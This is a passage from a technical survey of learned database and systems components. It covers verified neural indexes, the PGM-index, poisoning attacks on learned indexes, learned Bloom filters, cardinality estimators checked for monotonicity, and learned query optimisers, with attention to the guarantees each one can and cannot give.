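These results show that the method can work, but it struggled even with evenly spread keys, which Tan and colleagues chose because they are simpler than the skewed keys in the original experiments. The models may be part of the difficulty. A straight line has only two parameters, so it cannot follow every chance cluster among roughly 19,000 keys, however often Ouroboros retrains it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may be too strict for any network of the chosen form, and that the loop is not guaranteed to succeed. A developer who relaxes the bound until the model passes gets a valid guarantee, but a weaker one than planned. For a database that reads records in blocks, the difference between a bound of 100 positions and one of 200 may matter little.

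*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) improved the loop. The verifier now returns several counterexamples from different regions instead of one, and Ouroboros adds training examples around them. Before each full verification, Ouroboros tests the new network on old counterexamples and rejects it if it fails. Neither change made any difference for the index, which took 47 seconds to train on 120,000 keys with or without them, compared with 34 seconds for ordinary training. The error bound was now 1,000 positions, loose enough for the large first-stage network to pass in the first round.

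They also compared two ways of using the verifier's findings, on a single network with 145,000 skewed keys. Adding counterexamples to the training data produced a verified network in 4 hours. Adding a penalty to the training score for breaking the specification had not produced one after 24 hours.

The table compares learned indexes with other indexes on 150,000 keys from a standard test collection. Errors are measured in positions, and the figures for the learned indexes exclude the final search.

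| Index | Memory | Average error | Largest error | Time for one lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified networks | 47 KB | 245 | 906 | 351 microseconds |
| Same networks, unverified | 47 KB | 239 | 905 | 377 microseconds |
| Recursive model index, larger | 49 KB | 0.7 | 8 | 0.041 microseconds |
| Recursive model index, smaller | 6 KB | 1.2 | 20 | 0.049 microseconds |
| B-tree | 337 KB | – | – | 0.195 microseconds |

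Verification barely reduced the networks' accuracy, but they were already poor indexes. The B-tree was about 1,800 times faster for a single lookup. Wei and colleagues attribute this to unoptimised code and the transfer of data to and from a graphics processor. In large batches, the networks handled more lookups per second than the B-tree. Better engineering would not tighten the proven error bound, however. A binary search of all 150,000 keys needs at most 18 comparisons. Searching within the proven bound, 1,000 positions on either side of a prediction, needs at most 11, which is seven fewer. Searching 8 positions on either side, which was enough for every stored key in the larger recursive model index, needs at most five.

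Wei and colleagues point out that straight lines work especially well for keys that are single numbers, and they expect neural networks to do better on keys with many dimensions, such as text. That is plausible, but their index experiments used only single-number keys.

Verifying the two stages together remains difficult because the first model's output determines which second model runs, whereas most verifiers are designed for one fixed formula. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem in their benchmark by training one larger network to replace the whole hierarchy. The benchmark uses 150,000 keys and as many specification entries. They also suggest a shorter future specification that would require the network to be monotonic and would bound its error only on stored keys. These two conditions would also cover absent keys, by the argument about keys 8, 10 and 14.

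### An error bound that holds by construction

The PGM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giorgio Vinciguerra published in 2020, does not need a verifier. It is a learned index because its parameters come from the data, but it contains no neural network. Its builder chooses an error limit, ε, then fits straight lines to the keys and their positions. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) describes the procedure. The builder extends each line over as many keys as it can while keeping every prediction within ε of the true position, then starts a new one. This produces the smallest possible number of lines, called segments. The builder then indexes the segments in the same way, level by level, so that a lookup can find the right one quickly.

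Chen and Yao (2025), in *LMG Index*, state the resulting guarantee as a formula. For every key k in a segment,

|p̂(k) − p(k)| ≤ ε,

where p̂(k) is the predicted position and p(k) the true one. This is the property that Ouroboros tries to reach by repeated training, but here no segment can exist without it. Absent keys cause little trouble, because a rising straight line cannot jump up and down between two stored keys.

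Irregular data instead increase the index's memory use. The index has a few segments if the keys follow a few straight lines, and many if they don't. With m segments, the memory is proportional to m and the lookup time to log m + log ε. Sato and colleagues report that the worst case is still provably better than that of a B-tree.

For keys that are single numbers, the PGM-index therefore meets the safety requirement better than a verified network does. The developer can set its bound as tightly as memory allows, and it has no training loop that might fail. The case for neural networks rests on multi-dimensional keys, where Wei and colleagues say that methods like the PGM-index run into difficulties.

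Sato and colleagues write that high-performance databases and search engines have begun to adopt the PGM-index, but Chen and Yao call learned indexes in general largely experimental. Most designs do well on one or two measures, such as lookup speed, and badly on others, such as memory use after many updates, so it is hard to choose one for an unpredictable workload.

### Keys chosen to do damage

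The guarantees described so far apply to whatever keys the database holds. In many databases, outsiders contribute some of the keys, for example by adding places to a public map. *Poisoning* means adding keys chosen to make a learned index perform worse. It is a hard test of whether an index needs favorable data to perform well.

Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) made the first study of this kind, *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, which appeared at a database conference in 2022. They added poisoned keys equal to at most 20% of the number of legitimate keys. The mean squared error rose by up to 300 times for a recursive model index and up to 3,000 times for a single second-stage model, although the paper's abstract gives 3,000 for both. They could not measure lookup times because the original index's code was not public.

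The delay is likely to grow by less than these ratios. If the mean squared error rises 300-fold, the typical distance between a record's predicted and actual positions rises about 17-fold, since 17 squared is roughly 300. A binary search needs only about four more comparisons to cover a range 17 times as wide. A search that checks positions one by one would slow down more.

Later studies of ALEX, which accepts insertions, confirm this for keys added before the index is built. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, found that such keys slowed lookups by at most 3%, which was within measurement noise. Keys inserted while the index was running made lookups take up to 2.8 times as long. Each batch of insertions made ALEX expand or split parts of its structure, and the damage accumulated. Jue tested a conventional B-tree only with keys added beforehand, so the study can't show whether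 a B-tree would slow down less under the same insertions. By the end, an attacker who knew the index's internal state had little advantage over one who didn't. Jue warns that ordinary growth or a data migration could put similar stress on the index.

In *Learned-Database Systems Security* (2022), a hostile sequence of insertions made ALEX run out of memory and crash within seconds, a worse result than slow lookups. The same paper reports that the PGM-index has guarantees for all its operations, including insertions. But it also shows that even the PGM-index's response times can leak information about other users' data in a way that conventional indexes do not allow.

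Poisoning does not break the PGM-index's error bound, because the builder enforces it on whatever keys are present, but it can make the index much larger. When Sato and colleagues added 10% more keys, the number of segments and the size of the index grew by up to 120 times. A B+-tree, a common form of B-tree, should grow by only about 10%, because its memory use is proportional to the number of keys. The PGM-index's speed should suffer much less than its size, because lookup time depends on the logarithm of the number of segments. Even 120 times as many segments adds only about seven comparisons, although a larger index also fits less well into a processor's fast memory.

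These experiments assume a powerful attacker who knows every legitimate key. They are most useful for measuring the worst case, but a stronger attack might exist. Sato and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the number of segments that any choice of added keys could cause, and it was never more than 1.92 times the number their own attack caused. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives a tighter limit for the squared error of a single straight line. Over 3,000 test cases, that limit averaged 1.03 times the damage from the method of Kornaropoulos and colleagues. A developer could use such limits to decide how much memory to keep in reserve.

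None of these studies reports a running index losing a stored key. Poisoning slows an index and increases its memory use, and it can crash ALEX. A B-tree provides both good typical performance and predictable performance, which is a reason to keep using one where outsiders can write data.

### Bloom filters and the backup filter

A Bloom filter does a simpler job than an index, because it only checks whether a key could be in a set. Google's Bigtable database, for example, keeps Bloom filters in memory to avoid reading files on disk that do not contain the requested key. A false positive wastes some time, because the database reads a file that does not contain the key. A false negative is much worse, because the database skips the file that holds the record and the program that requested it does not receive it.

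The only errors a conventional Bloom filter makes are false positives. The filter consists of an array of bits, all initially zero, and several hash functions, each of which maps a key to a position in the array. Adding a key sets the bits at its positions to one. To test a key, the filter checks the same positions. If any bit is zero, the key is definitely not in the set. If all are one, the key may be in the set, but other keys could have set those bits. Using more memory makes false positives rarer. A 1% false-positive rate requires about 9.6 bits per key, and a 0.5% rate requires about 11.

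Kraska and colleagues proposed saving memory with a neural network that classifies keys as present or absent. The network gives each key a score, and a score above some threshold counts as "present". Some stored keys will score too low, and these would be false negatives. The builder can find them by running every stored key through the network, and puts them into a conventional Bloom filter, called a backup filter. A lookup checks the network first, then checks the backup filter if the network classifies the key as absent. The database skips the file only if the key fails both tests. Every stored key passes at least one of them, so false negatives are again impossible. This holds as long as the network classifies the stored keys the same way it did when the builder filled the backup filter, so retraining the network means rebuilding the filter too.

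Suppose the set has a million keys, and the network accepts half of them while also accepting 0.5% of absent keys. The backup filter holds the other half million and has a false-positive rate of 0.5% as well. An absent key gets through if the network wrongly accepts it, or if the network rejects it and the backup filter then accepts it:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 = 0.009975, or about 1%.

A plain filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would need 1.20 megabytes for the million keys. The backup filter needs more bits per key but holds only half as many keys, so it takes 0.69 megabytes. The learned version saves memory if the network takes less than the remaining 0.51 megabytes.

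One test used a set of 1.7 million web addresses of phishing pages. A small recurrent network, which reads an address one character at a time, took only 0.026 megabytes. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it missed 55% of the addresses in the set, which a backup Bloom filter then had to store. The network and backup filter together took 1.31 megabytes, 36% less than the 2.04 megabytes needed by a plain Bloom filter with a 1% false-positive rate. For an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, the network missed 76% of the addresses, and the saving fell to 15%.

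A further conventional filter in front of the network can improve on this, as *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching* (2018) shows. Let F_p be the network's false-positive rate and F_n the share of stored keys that it misses. A Bloom filter with j bits per key has a false-positive rate of about α^j, where α is a constant below 1. If the initial filter gets b₁ bits per stored key and the backup filter b₂, the overall rate is:

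α^b₁ × (F_p + (1 − F_p) × α^(b₂/F_n)).

The exponent is b₂/F_n because the backup filter holds only the missed keys, so each gets a larger share of its bits. Suppose a network with F_p = 1% misses half the keys, the budget is 6 bits per key, and α = 0.5. If the backup filter gets all 6 bits, the overall false positive rate is 1.02%, and giving the backup more memory cannot lower it below the network's own 1%. Dividing the same 6 bits optimally between the initial and backup filters lowers the rate to 0.31%. The initial filter holds every stored key, so it causes no false negatives either.

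Neither design restores the guarantee on false positives. A plain filter's false-positive rate holds for any queries chosen in advance, because its hash functions scatter all keys alike. The network's rate depends on which absent keys people look up. In the phishing experiment, the learned filter used 60% less memory than a plain filter with a 1% false-positive rate when the absent addresses were random, but only 21% less when they were legitimate addresses that resembled phishing pages. If the distribution of queries shifts, the filter could send the database to disk far more often than planned. This would only slow the database, because the filter would still lose no keys.

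### Proving a false-positive rate

Ouroboros can also attempt a proof about the false-positive rate. A reachability specification is too strict for this, since it allows no exceptions. Wei and colleagues instead use a *probabilistic specification*:

for x in X, Pr(f(x) is in Y) > P.

The network is deterministic, and the probability comes from drawing the input x at random from X. The statement therefore means that the network gives an acceptable answer on more than a fraction P of the inputs. For a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%, X is the set of absent keys, Y is the answer "absent" and P is 97.5%.

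The example filter records whether a crime has occurred at a given latitude and longitude in Boston, and its keys are 300,000 crime locations. Because each input has only two coordinates, the verifier can measure what share of the input area is safe. It starts with one large rectangle. If it cannot prove that the network is correct everywhere inside, it cuts the rectangle in half and tries each part. It accepts the network once the proven share of the area exceeds P, and rejects it once the share it has stopped trying to verify exceeds 1 − P.

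Lin and colleagues use a simpler approximation that ordinary verifiers can handle. They divide the map into 100 × 100 = 10,000 equal cells and verify each one separately. If 9,800 cells pass, the network is right on at least 98% of the area. The true share may be higher, because a single bad point makes a whole cell fail. Smaller cells reduce this underestimate but add work, since halving each cell's width and height quadruples the number of cells. Ten input dimensions with 100 divisions each would give 10²⁰ cells, so the method is practical only for a few dimensions.

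By default, the Ouroboros calculation treats every point on the map as equally likely to be queried, but real queries are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If people mostly ask about busy streets, and the network's errors lie along those streets, a network that is wrong on 2% of the area could be wrong on a much larger share of the queries. Developers can supply their own distribution, but then the proof's usefulness depends on how accurately they predict what people will ask.

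This network's false-positive rate was 56.2% without verification and 2.2% with it, even though the unverified version had scored 99.9% on ordinary test data. The verified filter was still larger and slower than the component it was meant to replace. It used 1,965 kilobytes and took 85 microseconds per query, while a plain Bloom filter with a 2% false-positive rate used 325 kilobytes and took 3 microseconds.

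The specification for stored keys is also weaker than the conventional guarantee of no false negatives. Wei and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both only limit the rate of false negatives, so a database that relied on such a network alone would fail to find some of its records. The database would still need the backup filter, which prevents every false negative whether or not anyone has verified the network.

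## Row-count estimates and query plans in databases

A database can usually run a query in many ways, all of which return the same rows. A bad row-count estimate can lead the query optimiser to pick a slow one, but the result is still correct, so the main safety question is how slow a query can become.

### From a query to a plan

People write database queries in SQL, a language for specifying which rows they want but not how to find them. As *Query Optimization in the Wild* describes, most optimisers turn the query into a tree of operations, such as reading a table or joining two tables. They simplify this tree with rules that cannot change the result, for example by applying conditions as early as possible. They then generate plans with different join orders and join methods, and keep the one they estimate will use the fewest computing resources. This estimate depends heavily on the number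 of rows at each step, called the *cardinality*.

Suppose a query finds the companies that made the films meeting some condition. A *loop join* looks up each matching film's companies through an index, which takes 0.1 milliseconds per film. A *hash join* reads the whole table of companies once, which takes 1 second, and then matches any number of films in almost no extra time. The two methods take equally long for 10,000 films. If the optimiser estimates that 100 films match, it picks the loop join, which should take 10 milliseconds. If 1 million films actually match, the loop join takes 100 seconds, while the hash join would have taken little more than 1 second.

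A large error does no harm if the best plan stays the same. If the optimiser expects 100 films and 5,000 match, the estimate is 50 times too low, but the loop join is still faster. If it expects 9,000 films and 11,000 match, it picks the slower method, but the query takes only a tenth of a second longer. So no single error limit separates harmless estimates from harmful ones.

Conventional estimators keep statistics about each column and usually assume the columns are independent. Suppose 5% of a million customers live in France and 2% live in Paris. Such an estimator would calculate that 5% of 2%, or 1,000 customers, have "France" in one column and "Paris" in another. The true number is 20,000, because everyone in Paris also lives in France. Correlations between tables are harder still to capture. In *Learned Cardinalities*, Kipf, Leis and colleagues (2018) give the example of French actors,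 who appear in romantic films more often than other actors do. They write that the estimates of all widely used databases are routinely wrong by orders of magnitude.

Conventional estimators are therefore much weaker competitors than the B-tree, since a learned estimator only has to improve on a poor guess.

### A network that estimates row counts

IBM's Db2 networks, described earlier, each cover one table. MSCN, the network that Kipf and colleagues proposed, can also estimate how many rows a join will return. For example, a query for films released after 2010 by company number 5 involves two tables (films, and the links between films and companies), one join and two conditions.

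MSCN receives the tables, joins and conditions as three separate sets. Each table and join has its own code, a list of zeros with a single one in a unique position. A condition consists of a code for the column, a code for the operator (=, < or >) and the value, scaled to between 0 and 1. The database also keeps 1,000 random rows from each table. It checks which of these meet the query's conditions and appends the result to the table's code as 1,000 ones and zeros.

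One small network processes every table in the query, another every join and a third every condition. MSCN averages the outputs within each set, so the order in which the query lists its tables makes no difference. A final network turns the three averages into a number w between 0 and 1. The row-count estimate is then:

min × (max / min)^w,

where min and max are the smallest and largest row counts in the training data. If these are 1 and 1 million, w = 0.5 means 1,000 rows. The formula also means that the estimate can never exceed the largest count seen in training, even if a query with more joins returns far more rows.

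For training, Kipf and colleagues generated 100,000 random queries with at most two joins on a database of 2.5 million film titles. They ran each query to find its true row count, then trained MSCN to minimise the average *q-error*, the factor by which an estimate is wrong in either direction:

q-error = max(estimate, true count) / min(estimate, true count).

If the true count is 10, estimates of 100 and 1 both have a q-error of 10. A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1.

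The finished MSCN model took up about 3 megabytes. It was about as accurate as the best sampling method on typical queries and much more reliable on hard ones. When none of the sampled rows meets a query's conditions, a sampling method has little information to estimate from, but MSCN can still use the conditions themselves. Another early study, *An Empirical Analysis of Deep Learning for Cardinality Estimation* (Ortiz, Balazinska and colleagues, 2019), reported average errors 72 to 98% lower than those of the PostgreSQL database. Giving the estimates to PostgreSQL's optimiser cut running times by up to 49%.

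Wu and Cong (2021), in *A Unified Deep Model of Learning from both Data and Queries*, warn that a model trained for low average error can be dominated by the common parts of the data and lose accuracy on the rare parts.

### The 2021 comparison

*Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2020), presented at a database conference in 2021, is the best-known test of these models. It compared five learned estimators with nine conventional ones on four real datasets, using 10,000 single-table test queries for each dataset.

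Three of the learned models predict the row count directly from the query: MSCN, a smaller neural network called LW-NN, and gradient-boosted trees called LW-XGB. The other two learn how the values in the table are distributed. Naru is a neural network that predicts each column's value from the columns before it. DeepDB, which is not a neural network in the usual sense, splits the table into groups of rows and columns, then adds and multiplies simple statistics about those groups.

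The table gives the q-errors on the largest dataset, which has 11.6 million rows. "99th percentile" means that 99% of the queries had a smaller error.

| Estimator | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1.19 | 78 | 3,255 | about 100,000 |
| Random sample of 1.5% of rows | 1.01 | 1.42 | 19 | 231 |
| MSCN | 1.02 | 5.30 | 25 | 351 |
| LW-NN | 1.16 | 3.29 | 22.1 | about 30,000 |
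| LW-XGB | 1.00 | 1.68 | 6.22 | about 30,000 |
| DeepDB | 1.02 | 1.86 | 5.88 | 5,086 |
| Naru | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 16 |

All seven methods had excellent median errors and differed only on the worst few percent of queries, where Naru was by far the best. Across the four datasets, the best learned model's maximum error was 28 to 1,758 times smaller than that of the best of three database products. But on this dataset, a plain random sample had a lower maximum error than four of the five learned models, so learning alone does not prevent extreme errors.

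Accuracy also required more time and careful tuning. The database products collected their statistics in seconds, while most learned models took minutes or hours to train. Naru took more than four hours on the largest dataset, even with a graphics processor. The products planned a whole query in 1 or 2 milliseconds. DeepDB took about 25 milliseconds to make one estimate on the larger datasets, and an optimiser may need many estimates per query. Poorly chosen training settings could make a model's largest error up to 100,000 times larger.

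Wang and colleagues then tested the models on changing data. They added 20% new rows with very different correlations between the columns, and spread the 10,000 queries over a fixed period that began when the models started updating. If the period is 100 minutes and the update takes 75, the outdated model answers three quarters of the queries. Many learned models could not keep up with fast changes. In one test on the largest dataset, DeepDB's 99th-percentile error was about 100 times that of a commercial database, because its quick update did not capture the new correlations.

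This test was deliberately severe. The researchers created the new rows by sorting every column separately, which makes the columns as strongly correlated as possible, and few real tables change that much at once. A further test on artificial data is more relevant to ordinary use because it covered a pattern common in real databases, where one column completely determines another, roughly as "Paris" determines "France". In that case, the learned models' largest errors rose 10 to 100 times.

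These numbers describe models from 2018 to 2020, and no one seems to have published a full repetition with newer ones. Training has since come to require fewer resources in at least one product, IBM's Db2. Handling changing data remains a research problem, and *SWatcher+* (2026) is about deploying learned estimators on such data.

### Estimates that contradict each other

While running these tests, Wang and colleagues noticed a stranger kind of error. When they narrowed one condition in a query from the range 320 to 800 to the range 340 to 740, the true row count fell, but LW-XGB's estimate rose by 60.8%. They drew up five simple rules that any sensible estimator should follow and checked which models did.

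| Rule | Requirement | Models that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A stricter condition must not raise the estimate | Naru, MSCN, LW-NN, LW-XGB |
| Consistency | If a range is split in two, the estimates for the parts must add up to the estimate for the whole | Naru, MSCN, LW-NN, LW-XGB |
| Stability | The same query must always get the same estimate | Naru |
| Fidelity-A | A query that covers all possible values must match every row | MSCN, LW-NN, LW-XGB |
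| Fidelity-B | An impossible condition, such as "at least 100 and at most 10", must match no rows | MSCN, LW-NN, LW-XGB |

Naru, the most accurate model, breaks the stability rule because it uses random sampling to produce each estimate. When researchers ran the same query 2,000 times, the estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992, while the true count was 1,036. DeepDB follows all five rules because of the way it combines its statistics, but its largest error on the big dataset was over 5,000.

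Some violations are easy to repair; a few lines of ordinary code can detect an impossible condition and return zero. The others matter mainly to the people who maintain and use the database. Users expect a query to run faster when they add a condition, and an engineer investigating a slow query needs to get the same plan the customer got.

### Checking monotonicity with two copies of a network

Monotonicity is the rule that researchers have turned into a specification for a verifier. Consider two queries:

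- Query A asks for films released from 2010 to 2014.
- Query B asks for films released from 2010 to 2019.

Every film in query A's result is also in query B's, so the estimate for B must not be smaller than the estimate for A. If a network estimates 40,000 films for A and 30,000 for B, at least one estimate is wrong. A developer can see this without running either query, which makes this specification more practical to check than one that requires estimates to be close to the true counts.

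For the general rule, let each query be a list of numbers x that rise as the query gets wider. For a range of dates, these could be the end date and the negative of the start date. With f as the network and X as the set of queries that the rule covers, the specification that Lin and colleagues use amounts to:

for all x and x′ in X: if xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ for every i, then f(x) ≥ f(x′).

A reachability specification restricts the output for one input, but this rule compares the outputs for two. Lin and colleagues therefore join two identical copies of the network into a larger one. It takes both queries as input, passes one to each copy and subtracts the second estimate from the first:

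g(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) − f(x₂).

If x₁ is the narrower query, the rule becomes "g must not be above zero", which is an ordinary reachability specification. Existing verifiers can check it, and a counterexample is a pair of queries whose estimates contradict each other. (The specification format introduced for the 2026 verification competition can refer to several uses of one network directly, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.)

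In Lin and colleagues' example, the two queries differ only in a year, which is below 2015 in the first and above 2015 in the second. A single proof covers every such pair, but not 2011 and 2013, which are both on the same side of 2015. Since years are whole numbers, a developer could cover all pairs by repeating the check with a dividing line between every two neighbouring years.

The joined network has twice as many inputs, 308 instead of 154. For a version of MSCN with 103,000 parameters, the verifier αβ-CROWN took an average of 35 seconds per monotonicity check, compared with 12 seconds for a check that the estimates were close to the true counts. For a version with 25 million parameters, the averages were 125 and 150 seconds, with a limit of 180 seconds per check. The other verifier, Marabou, could not handle these networks. A check can end by finding a counterexample, so these times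 don't show that the networks are monotonic.

Monotonicity is also a weak requirement on its own, since a network that estimates 1 row for every query satisfies it. Monotonicity is more useful when combined with some known row counts, much as it is for a learned index. Suppose the true counts are 40,000 for query A and 80,000 for query B, and the network's estimates are within a factor of 2 of both. For the films of 2010 to 2017, a monotonic network's estimate must then lie between 20,000 and 160,000. The true count must lie between 40,000 and 80,000, so the q-error is at most 4, even though nobody has counted those films.

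Lin and colleagues call many of their specifications "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey", and the label suits this one. A small violation may not change any query plan, and a network that satisfies the specification can still misestimate row counts badly enough to cause a very slow plan.

### Learning to choose the plan

Better row-count estimates don't always lead to better plans, because many estimation errors have no effect on the plan and only a few have a large effect. Some researchers have therefore trained networks on the running time of the plan itself.

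*Neo* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2019) was the first optimiser to learn the whole task of query planning. It first collects the plans that PostgreSQL's optimiser produces for a set of sample queries, along with their running times. It uses these to train a network that predicts how long a complete or partial plan will take. For a new query, Neo builds a plan by repeatedly extending the partial plan with the lowest predicted time. The database runs the finished plan, and Neo adds the measured time to its training data. After a short training period, Neo performed about as well on Oracle's and Microsoft's databases as their built-in optimisers.

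Neo chooses the join order, the method for each join and how to read each table. The database's ordinary code carries out the plan, adding any sorting or hashing steps it needs. Every plan computes the correct result, even when Neo chooses poorly. But Neo learns that a plan is slow by running it, so a user has to wait for that query.

*Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020), by much of the same team, keeps the existing optimiser and only gives it hints. A hint is a switch that many databases already have, such as "do not use loop joins". The paper shows why one setting can't suit all queries. In PostgreSQL, turning off loop joins made one benchmark query three times faster and another almost 50 times slower.

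For each query, Bao gets one plan from the existing optimiser for each combination of hints. A neural network predicts each plan's running time, and Bao runs the plan with the lowest prediction. If the network were trained in the usual way, Bao would keep choosing plans already predicted to be fast and never discover better ones. Bao therefore uses Thompson sampling, which adds some randomness to the network's parameters at each retraining, so that it sometimes tries plans whose speed is uncertain. Bao outperformed the existing optimisers after about an hour of training. If a hint causes trouble, an engineer can identify it and forbid it for similar queries.

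Bao can choose only among plans that the existing optimiser produces. This rules out many absurd plans, but a single hint can still do serious damage, as the query that became 50 times slower shows. Because Bao uses Thompson sampling, users' queries will also occasionally serve as experiments.

### Why slowdowns matter more than averages

Marcus and colleagues observe that earlier learned optimisers often beat conventional ones on average but made some queries 100 times slower, which many applications cannot accept. The usual demand is therefore that no query become much slower than it was under the old optimiser. With T for running time and s for the tolerated slowdown, say 0.05 for 5%, this means:

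T_new(q) ≤ (1 + s) × T_old(q) for every query q.

The old plan is the standard, whether or not it was good, because people have already scheduled their work around its running time. If a nightly report takes 20 minutes and has to be ready by morning, finishing in 10 is a small benefit, but taking 10 hours is a failure.

Learned optimisers can fail even on total running time. *LQRS* (2025) tested one called Lero on the data-processing system Spark SQL. Lero cut the total from 13,149 seconds to 4,232 on one benchmark but raised it from 5,821 seconds to 33,212 on another. The paper's own optimiser, which can revise a plan while the query is running, was faster than Spark SQL's on both.

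A verifier cannot prove the inequality, because running time depends on the data, the machine and whatever else is running, as well as on the neural network. Even an unchanged plan can vary in running time. When Microsoft's engineers ran the same jobs ten times each with the same settings, the running time of more than 90% of them varied by over 5%. Databases therefore rely on detecting slow plans and limiting the harm they cause.

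### Ways to limit slowdowns

The simplest way to guard against a slower new plan is to keep the old one. According to *Query Optimization in the Wild*, Microsoft's SQL Server stores the plans it has used for each query and can return to the last good one if a new plan is slower. Oracle keeps a set of approved plans for each query. These methods work with any optimiser, learned or not, but only for recurring queries, and SQL Server's method reacts only after someone has experienced the slowdown.

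Another way is to delay the decision until the true row count is known. SQL Server and Oracle can choose between a hash join and a loop join while the query is running. In the film example, the database would count the matching films first and use the loop join only if there were fewer than 10,000. The estimate would then no longer affect the choice of method for that join, but it would still affect the order of the joins.

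*Conformal prediction* tries to give a warning before the query runs. It is a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a range for its next one. Liu, Giridhara and Sabek (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization*, applied it to three learned optimisers. They first run a set of K plans and record how far each actual running time t was from the predicted time p. They sort these errors and choose one near the top of the list, C, so that for a new plan:

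Pr(p − C ≤ t ≤ p + C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Suppose K is 99 and δ is 10%. If the new plan comes from the same mix of queries as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error, which becomes C. If C is 200 milliseconds and the prediction is 500, the query should take between 300 and 700 milliseconds, with a probability of at least 90%.

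The method works with any model, however inaccurate, but a poor model produces a wide range. For the three most common patterns of steps in plans by Balsa, an optimiser that builds whole plans as Neo does, C averaged about 3.1 seconds, which is very wide for queries that should finish in a second or two. Higher confidence also requires more data. K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, so 90% confidence requires at least 9 plans and 99.9% requires at least 999.

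Liu and colleagues also used the method to trigger a fallback. While Balsa was still building a plan, their software checked whether the predicted time plus a safety margin stayed under 2 seconds. If it didn't, PostgreSQL's optimiser planned the query instead, which happened for 10 queries. PostgreSQL's plan was faster for 7 of them, saving 12 seconds, or 22% of their running time. For the other 3, Balsa's plan also exceeded the limit but was faster than PostgreSQL's, so the fallback slowed them down. The check compares a plan with a fixed limit rather than with PostgreSQL's plan, so it doesn't enforce the inequality above.

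The guarantee also depends on new queries resembling the old ones. When the researchers calibrated the method on one benchmark and tested it on another, the ranges contained the true running time only about 62% of the time instead of the intended 80%. They restored the 80% by measuring how much the distribution of errors had shifted and widening the ranges. This requires running a sample of the new queries first, and the measurement may be unreliable. They measured a shift of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can lower the probability that a range contains the true running time by at most 7 percentage points. The actual drop was about 18 points, so the true shift was probably larger.

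### Evidence from production

Microsoft has published the most detailed account of a learned method that steers an optimiser in production. Its internal system SCOPE runs hundreds of thousands of data-processing jobs a day. SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules, most of which engineers can switch on or off, so there are far too many combinations to try each one, as Bao does. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which changes only one rule per job so that engineers know which change to reverse if the job slows down.

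QO-Advisor can work in advance because more than 60% of SCOPE's jobs recur with the same structure. Each day, a learned model suggests one rule change for each suitable job. The optimiser replans the job with that change, and QO-Advisor drops the suggestion if the estimated cost doesn't fall. It then runs some of the remaining jobs in a test environment. A second model, a linear regression, uses the results to predict the change in computing time. The rule change goes into production only if the predicted reduction is at least 10%.

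The tests are necessary because the optimiser's own cost estimates predict running time poorly. Among jobs with large estimated improvements, over 40% became slower. A single test run isn't reliable either, since more than 40% of jobs became slower when the engineers repeated the comparison a week later. With the second model, 91% of the jobs predicted to save at least 10% used less computing time.

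The published results cover 70 jobs from one day, run in the test environment. Total computing time fell by 14.3% and total running time by 8.9%. About 80% of the jobs ran faster, one of them by more than 90%. The other 20% ran slower, by about 45% in the worst case. Based on these results, Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for one production workload in November 2021.

This improves total cost but doesn't meet the requirement that no query become much slower. Zhang and colleagues warn that slowdowns in even 1% of jobs could overwhelm the product team with customer complaints. QO-Advisor usually has a suggestion for about 5% of the jobs in a workload, so if a fifth of those run slower, 1% of all jobs do. Some of the slowdowns were probably random variation, and customers may not notice the small ones. The engineers describe their protection against slowdowns as "best effort".

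*HERO* (2024), which presents a later optimiser based on hints, points out that the caution of changing one rule at a time also limits how much a job can gain. Companies have generally accepted this limit. Google's BigQuery uses records of earlier runs to improve the plans of similar queries, and Amazon's Redshift uses machine learning to decide which intermediate results to store for reuse. SQL Server compares its row-count estimates with the actual counts and, for queries that recur, changes its assumption about how strongly the columns are correlated. All three leave the conventional optimiser in place. *Query Optimization in the Wild*, written from inside Microsoft, compares this approach to fitting a pacemaker, and replacing the whole optimiser, as Neo does, to a heart transplant.

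## Storage-latency prediction in the operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel has only a few microseconds (millionths of a second) to decide where to send a disk read, so it can't test the decision first, as Microsoft's engineers can test a change to a query plan before customers depend on it. As with query plans, a bad decision causes a delay but does not change the data returned, because every copy of the data is identical. The main safety question is how long the slowest reads take.

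### Why the kernel leaves so little room

Only the kernel has full control of the hardware, so a program that needs data from a disk must request it from the kernel and usually waits for the reply. Any time the kernel spends on a decision makes the request take longer. Hao, Toksoz and colleagues (2020) found in *LinnOS* that reads from flash drives under typical data-centre loads took over 200 microseconds more than half the time. They allowed about 5 microseconds for a prediction, which is less than 3% of such a read.

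Memory is limited too, because programs cannot use what the kernel reserves. Kernel code also normally uses only whole numbers, which is a problem for neural networks because they normally calculate with fractions such as 0.417. The processor holds these fractions in floating-point registers, which still contain a program's numbers when the kernel takes over from it. To use fractions, kernel code would have to save and restore those registers around every calculation.

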